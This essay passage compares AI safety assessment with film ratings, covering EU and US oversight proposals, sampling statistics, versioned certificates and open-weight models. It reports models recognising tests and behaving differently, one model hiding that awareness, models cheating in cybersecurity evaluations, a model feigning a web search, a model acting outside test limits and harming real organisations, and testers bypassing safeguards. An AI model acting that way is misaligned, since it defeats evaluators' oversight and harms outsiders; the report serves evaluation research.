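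The European Union can act against a dangerous model itself, without relying on gatekeepers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand information, evaluate a model and order its developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

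The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, so the developer does not choose who examines its model. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. Developers can release these models without the Commission's approval, so the law is not a licensing system. But a developer that could lose access to the European market has a good reason to pay for a thorough voluntary assessment before release.

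The US Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 rested on national security, not on a general AI safety law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would introduce more regular checks. A federal centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year and give it access to unredacted records. The centre could discipline the IVOs and refer problems to the attorney general.

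That draft would make assessment compulsory but, according to the California Assembly's analysis, would not let the centre block a release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state laws for three years, and that one safety group thought the plan did too little about advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft and introduced in the House in July, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The plans it describes concern catastrophic risks (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act*), so the bill would probably do little about a companion chatbot that mishandles a teenager's crisis.

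Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to go further than voluntary certification. In a June 2026 essay, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic might gain from such a rule because it can afford the tests more easily than a small competitor can. But the plan would prevent developers from avoiding assessment by selling through their own websites, which a voluntary scheme allows.

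## Why an AI system is harder to rate than a film

A government that blocks dangerous models, as Amodei proposes, still needs a test that can identify them. CARA's raters can watch a whole film, but someone assessing a chatbot can't see everything it will say, and the developer may change the chatbot a week after the assessment.

### Testing a sample

People can send a chatbot any message, so testers try a sample and use it to estimate how often the chatbot fails.

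Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations with a chatbot and find no failures. If the chatbot fails in a share p of all conversations, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3 percent, but they can't rule out a rate just below that. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n.

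The table applies the rule to a chatbot that has a million conversations a day. The true number of failures could be much lower, or even zero.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Most failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row uses the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and comes from Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). The rule assumes that tests are independent, but test writers often produce many versions of the same request. If requests come in families of 25 and results within each family are slightly correlated, Kaur calculates that a test set counts as only 29 percent of its nominal size. A thousand clean tests would then count as about 290 independent ones, and the upper limit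 would rise to about 1 percent.

The tests also need to resemble real use. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 messages from real users and found the test requests were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The test requests may be closer to what attackers type, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

Kaur nevertheless thinks such tests work well for common failures. If a system passes 299 tests in a row without a failure, a tester can rule out a failure rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Exposing a product that fails often takes even fewer tests. ChatGPT for Teens missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made, so a tester who tried ten such cases would have had about a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

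Researchers can also predict rarer failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each question in a small sample was to produce a harmful answer, even when the likelihood was tiny. They used the riskiest of these questions to predict how risky the worst questions in a much larger sample would be. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 percent of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts are useful as warnings but too imprecise for a rating with narrow grades.

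In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) estimated how often a new model would fail after release. They took real conversations between users and an older ChatGPT model, had the newer model write the next answer, and used AI graders to count the failures. Their predictions for three models were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error involved a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

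Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would produce that failure about once every ten days.

### Changes after the test

The MPA's contract requires every copy of a film to match the one CARA rated. An AI developer can change the model, its safeguards, its standing instructions or the tools it can use, and users may not notice. Duffy notes in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that AI models often gain new capabilities every week or month, whereas most physical products change little after they go on sale.

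Assessors may not test the version that goes on sale. METR (2026) reports that it tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and dates its observations to 23 September. Anthropic released the model almost seven weeks later, on 9 November. METR could explain this in a written summary, but not in a one-letter rating.

The previous version, 5.1, had come out only ten weeks earlier, and METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days. If a rater started on release day and took that long, the model would go unrated for two of the ten weeks before its replacement came out.

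The rating also depends on which product it covers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A single rating for the model would mislead customers of one product or the other.

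A versioned certificate would deal with part of this problem. It would list the model version, safeguards, instructions and tools that the assessor tested, and it would lapse if the developer substantially changed any of them. CARA already requires a new rating for a re-edited film. But an AI developer may change its product far more often than a distributor re-edits a film, so someone would have to decide which changes were substantial.

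A certificate that expired only when a new model came out would miss many changes in how often the system fails. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates typically varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although the largest jumps came with new models. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

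Continuous testing would suit such products better. An assessor could run the same tests every week and publish the current failure rate with its date. Outsiders could do some of this without a developer's private data. Williams and colleagues also ran their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is good enough to spot a large change in one product but not to rank close competitors. Somebody would also have to keep paying for the tests, whereas a film's producer normally pays for one rating.

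### Behaviour during a test

A film plays the same way for a rater as for anyone else, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute based partly on 25 expert interviews, finds that the most advanced models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. If a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, its rating will be too favourable.

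Standard tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the standard test conversations as tests, but only 5.4 percent of those from real use. Exam-style questions were one obvious clue.

A model that recognises a test may still behave normally. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models whose output stated that they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when researchers tried to suppress that model's awareness of tests, it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, although the awareness accounted for part of its improvement.

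Those results are reassuring about particular models, but an assessor can't assume they apply to the next one. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and did not always write this down, so reading its written reasoning would not reveal every case. One outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

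The FTC's undercover shoppers looked like ordinary customers, so businesses could not easily tell they were being tested. The closest equivalent for AI is a test built from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed such conversations, the model showed signs of recognising a test almost as rarely as in real use.

Agents are harder to test this way because they read files, run programs and send requests to other computers. The OpenAI team had a second AI model imitate the replies those tools would give. A third model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones and chose the wrong one 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. UK AISI also thinks existing methods of overseeing AI largely still work, though it expects some to weaken.

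Models can also distort a test by breaking its rules. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating sometimes tried it in cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for the solution. A successful cheat makes a model look more capable than it is. The institute's staff read the records by hand to prevent this, but assessors may not have time to do so if a new version comes out every ten weeks.

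### People who never chose the product

Parents can keep a child from seeing the violence in an R-rated film by not letting the child watch it. Researchers who link violent films to youth violence would say films can also hurt people who never watched them. But that harm depends on what a viewer does later and is hard to trace.

An AI system can harm people other than its users much more directly than a film can harm people outside its audience. Duffy recalls that xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of women and children when users asked it to undress them digitally. A warning label on Grok might have informed those users, but it could not have protected the people in the pictures.

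A label warning that a model is good at breaking into computers might even attract criminals, just as unrated DVDs attracted many buyers who expected stronger material. Safeguards are more useful here than labels, but they are also imperfect. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported in December 2025 that testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they had tried. The time they needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

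Assessing whether a product suits children is different from assessing catastrophic risk. The Youth AI Safety Institute limits its ratings to "the impact to kids today" and leaves out possible future harms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers catastrophic harm, including from models that act against their developer's intentions.

| | Suitability for children | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
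| Who could be hurt | Mainly the child using the product | Anyone |
| Example of a failure | Missing a sign of suicidal thoughts | Helping someone make a biological weapon |
| Who can act on the result | Parents, schools and app stores | Developers and governments |

A product can do well on an assessment of risks to its users and badly on one of risks to other people, or the reverse. A small companion chatbot might encourage self-harm but be too weak to help anyone build a weapon. A powerful model might treat teenagers carefully and still be dangerous if a hacker used it. A single overall grade would hide this difference. Parents can avoid a chatbot that does badly on the first assessment, but that won't protect their child from a biological weapon someone else builds with AI.

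Sampling is also least useful for catastrophic risks, because one failure may be too many. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To decide whether harmful answers occur once in 10,000 tries or half as often, the regulator would need about 92,000 tests with no harmful answers.

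A skilled attack can provide the same evidence much faster. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert's method succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models but only 10 percent of safe ones. One failed attack would then be as strong a sign of safety as about 2,200 clean routine tests for a harm that a dangerous model produces once in 1,000 tries. Those percentages are difficult to learn because the method has to be tried on models already known to be dangerous or safe.

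### Harm before release

AI models have already affected outsiders during testing, whereas a film can't hurt the public while it is still being edited. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given the models access. One case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

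In a separate British test, the testers deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made it less certain how its models behave.

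Developers also use new models themselves before they sell them. Anthropic's risk report covers this internal use as a separate risk and describes a review that takes place before internal use begins. According to the report, some kinds of misaligned behaviour are more likely to lead to a catastrophe through the company's own use of a model than through customers' use.

A rating issued just before release, as CARA's usually is, would come too late for these risks. Assessors would have to examine a model in a sealed environment before employees started using it. Williams and colleagues tried something close to this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using simulated tools so that an unreleased model could not damage live systems. But an outside assessor needs the developer's cooperation to do this. The Youth AI Safety Institute, for example, can test a chatbot without permission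 only once the public can use it.

### Models that anyone can alter

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can alter it and pass it on, so no single seller could sign a contract like the MPA's or withdraw every copy. Someone may train the model to ignore its safeguards and share the result under a similar name. That version is in effect a different model, and the original rating is little help in predicting how it behaves.

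Even a well-meant change can be hard to assess. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) considers a model given extra training on examples of secure computer code. Running the original and altered versions 2,000 times each would typically produce no failures. By the rule of three, either could still fail up to 0.15 percent of the time, so the tests can't show whether the training helped. The paper proposes artificially pushing the model in the opposite direction until failures are common enough to count, then calculating the normal rate from those results.

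Unlike ChatGPT, an unaltered open-weight model is like a film in that its file never changes. Anyone can check that a copy matches the one assessors tested, and another assessor can repeat the tests years later, so a versioned certificate would work well for that file. To cover altered copies, assessors could try to remove the safeguards before the developer publishes the model, and report how dangerous the result was. They could also rate an app that a company builds on the model, because the app has a seller.

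### The AI products most like films

CDT notes that proposals for outside assessment cover AI systems ranging from simple ones with one well-defined use to complex ones with many uses. The simple systems are much more like films. The table compares five kinds of product.

| Product | How much testers can check | Whether it stays the same | Who it could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of AI-written stories, finished before sale | All of it | Yes | Mainly the reader |
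| Offline toy or tutor limited to one subject | Most common uses | Until the next update | Mainly the child |
| General chatbot with a teen mode | A sample | No | The user and others |
| Agent that can send emails and run programs | A sample, partly in simulation | No | Anyone it can reach |
| Open-weight frontier model | A sample of the original | The original does, altered copies do not | Anyone |

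The story collection is the closest match to a film, because a panel of parents could read every page before it went on sale. CARA can rate a film made with AI tools in the usual way. An offline tutor is the next closest match, provided its maker tells the assessor about updates.

A chatbot for teenagers is harder to rate than a film, but parents have much the same question about both. Testers can measure the chatbot's common failures, so a rating could be useful if it carried a date and the assessor repeated the tests often. An age rating for agents and frontier models would leave out the harm they could do to people other than the user.

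Developers can make a product easier to rate by keeping one model version for longer, connecting fewer tools or limiting it to a few subjects. That would be reasonable for a children's toy, but a general-purpose assistant would lose much of what people pay for.
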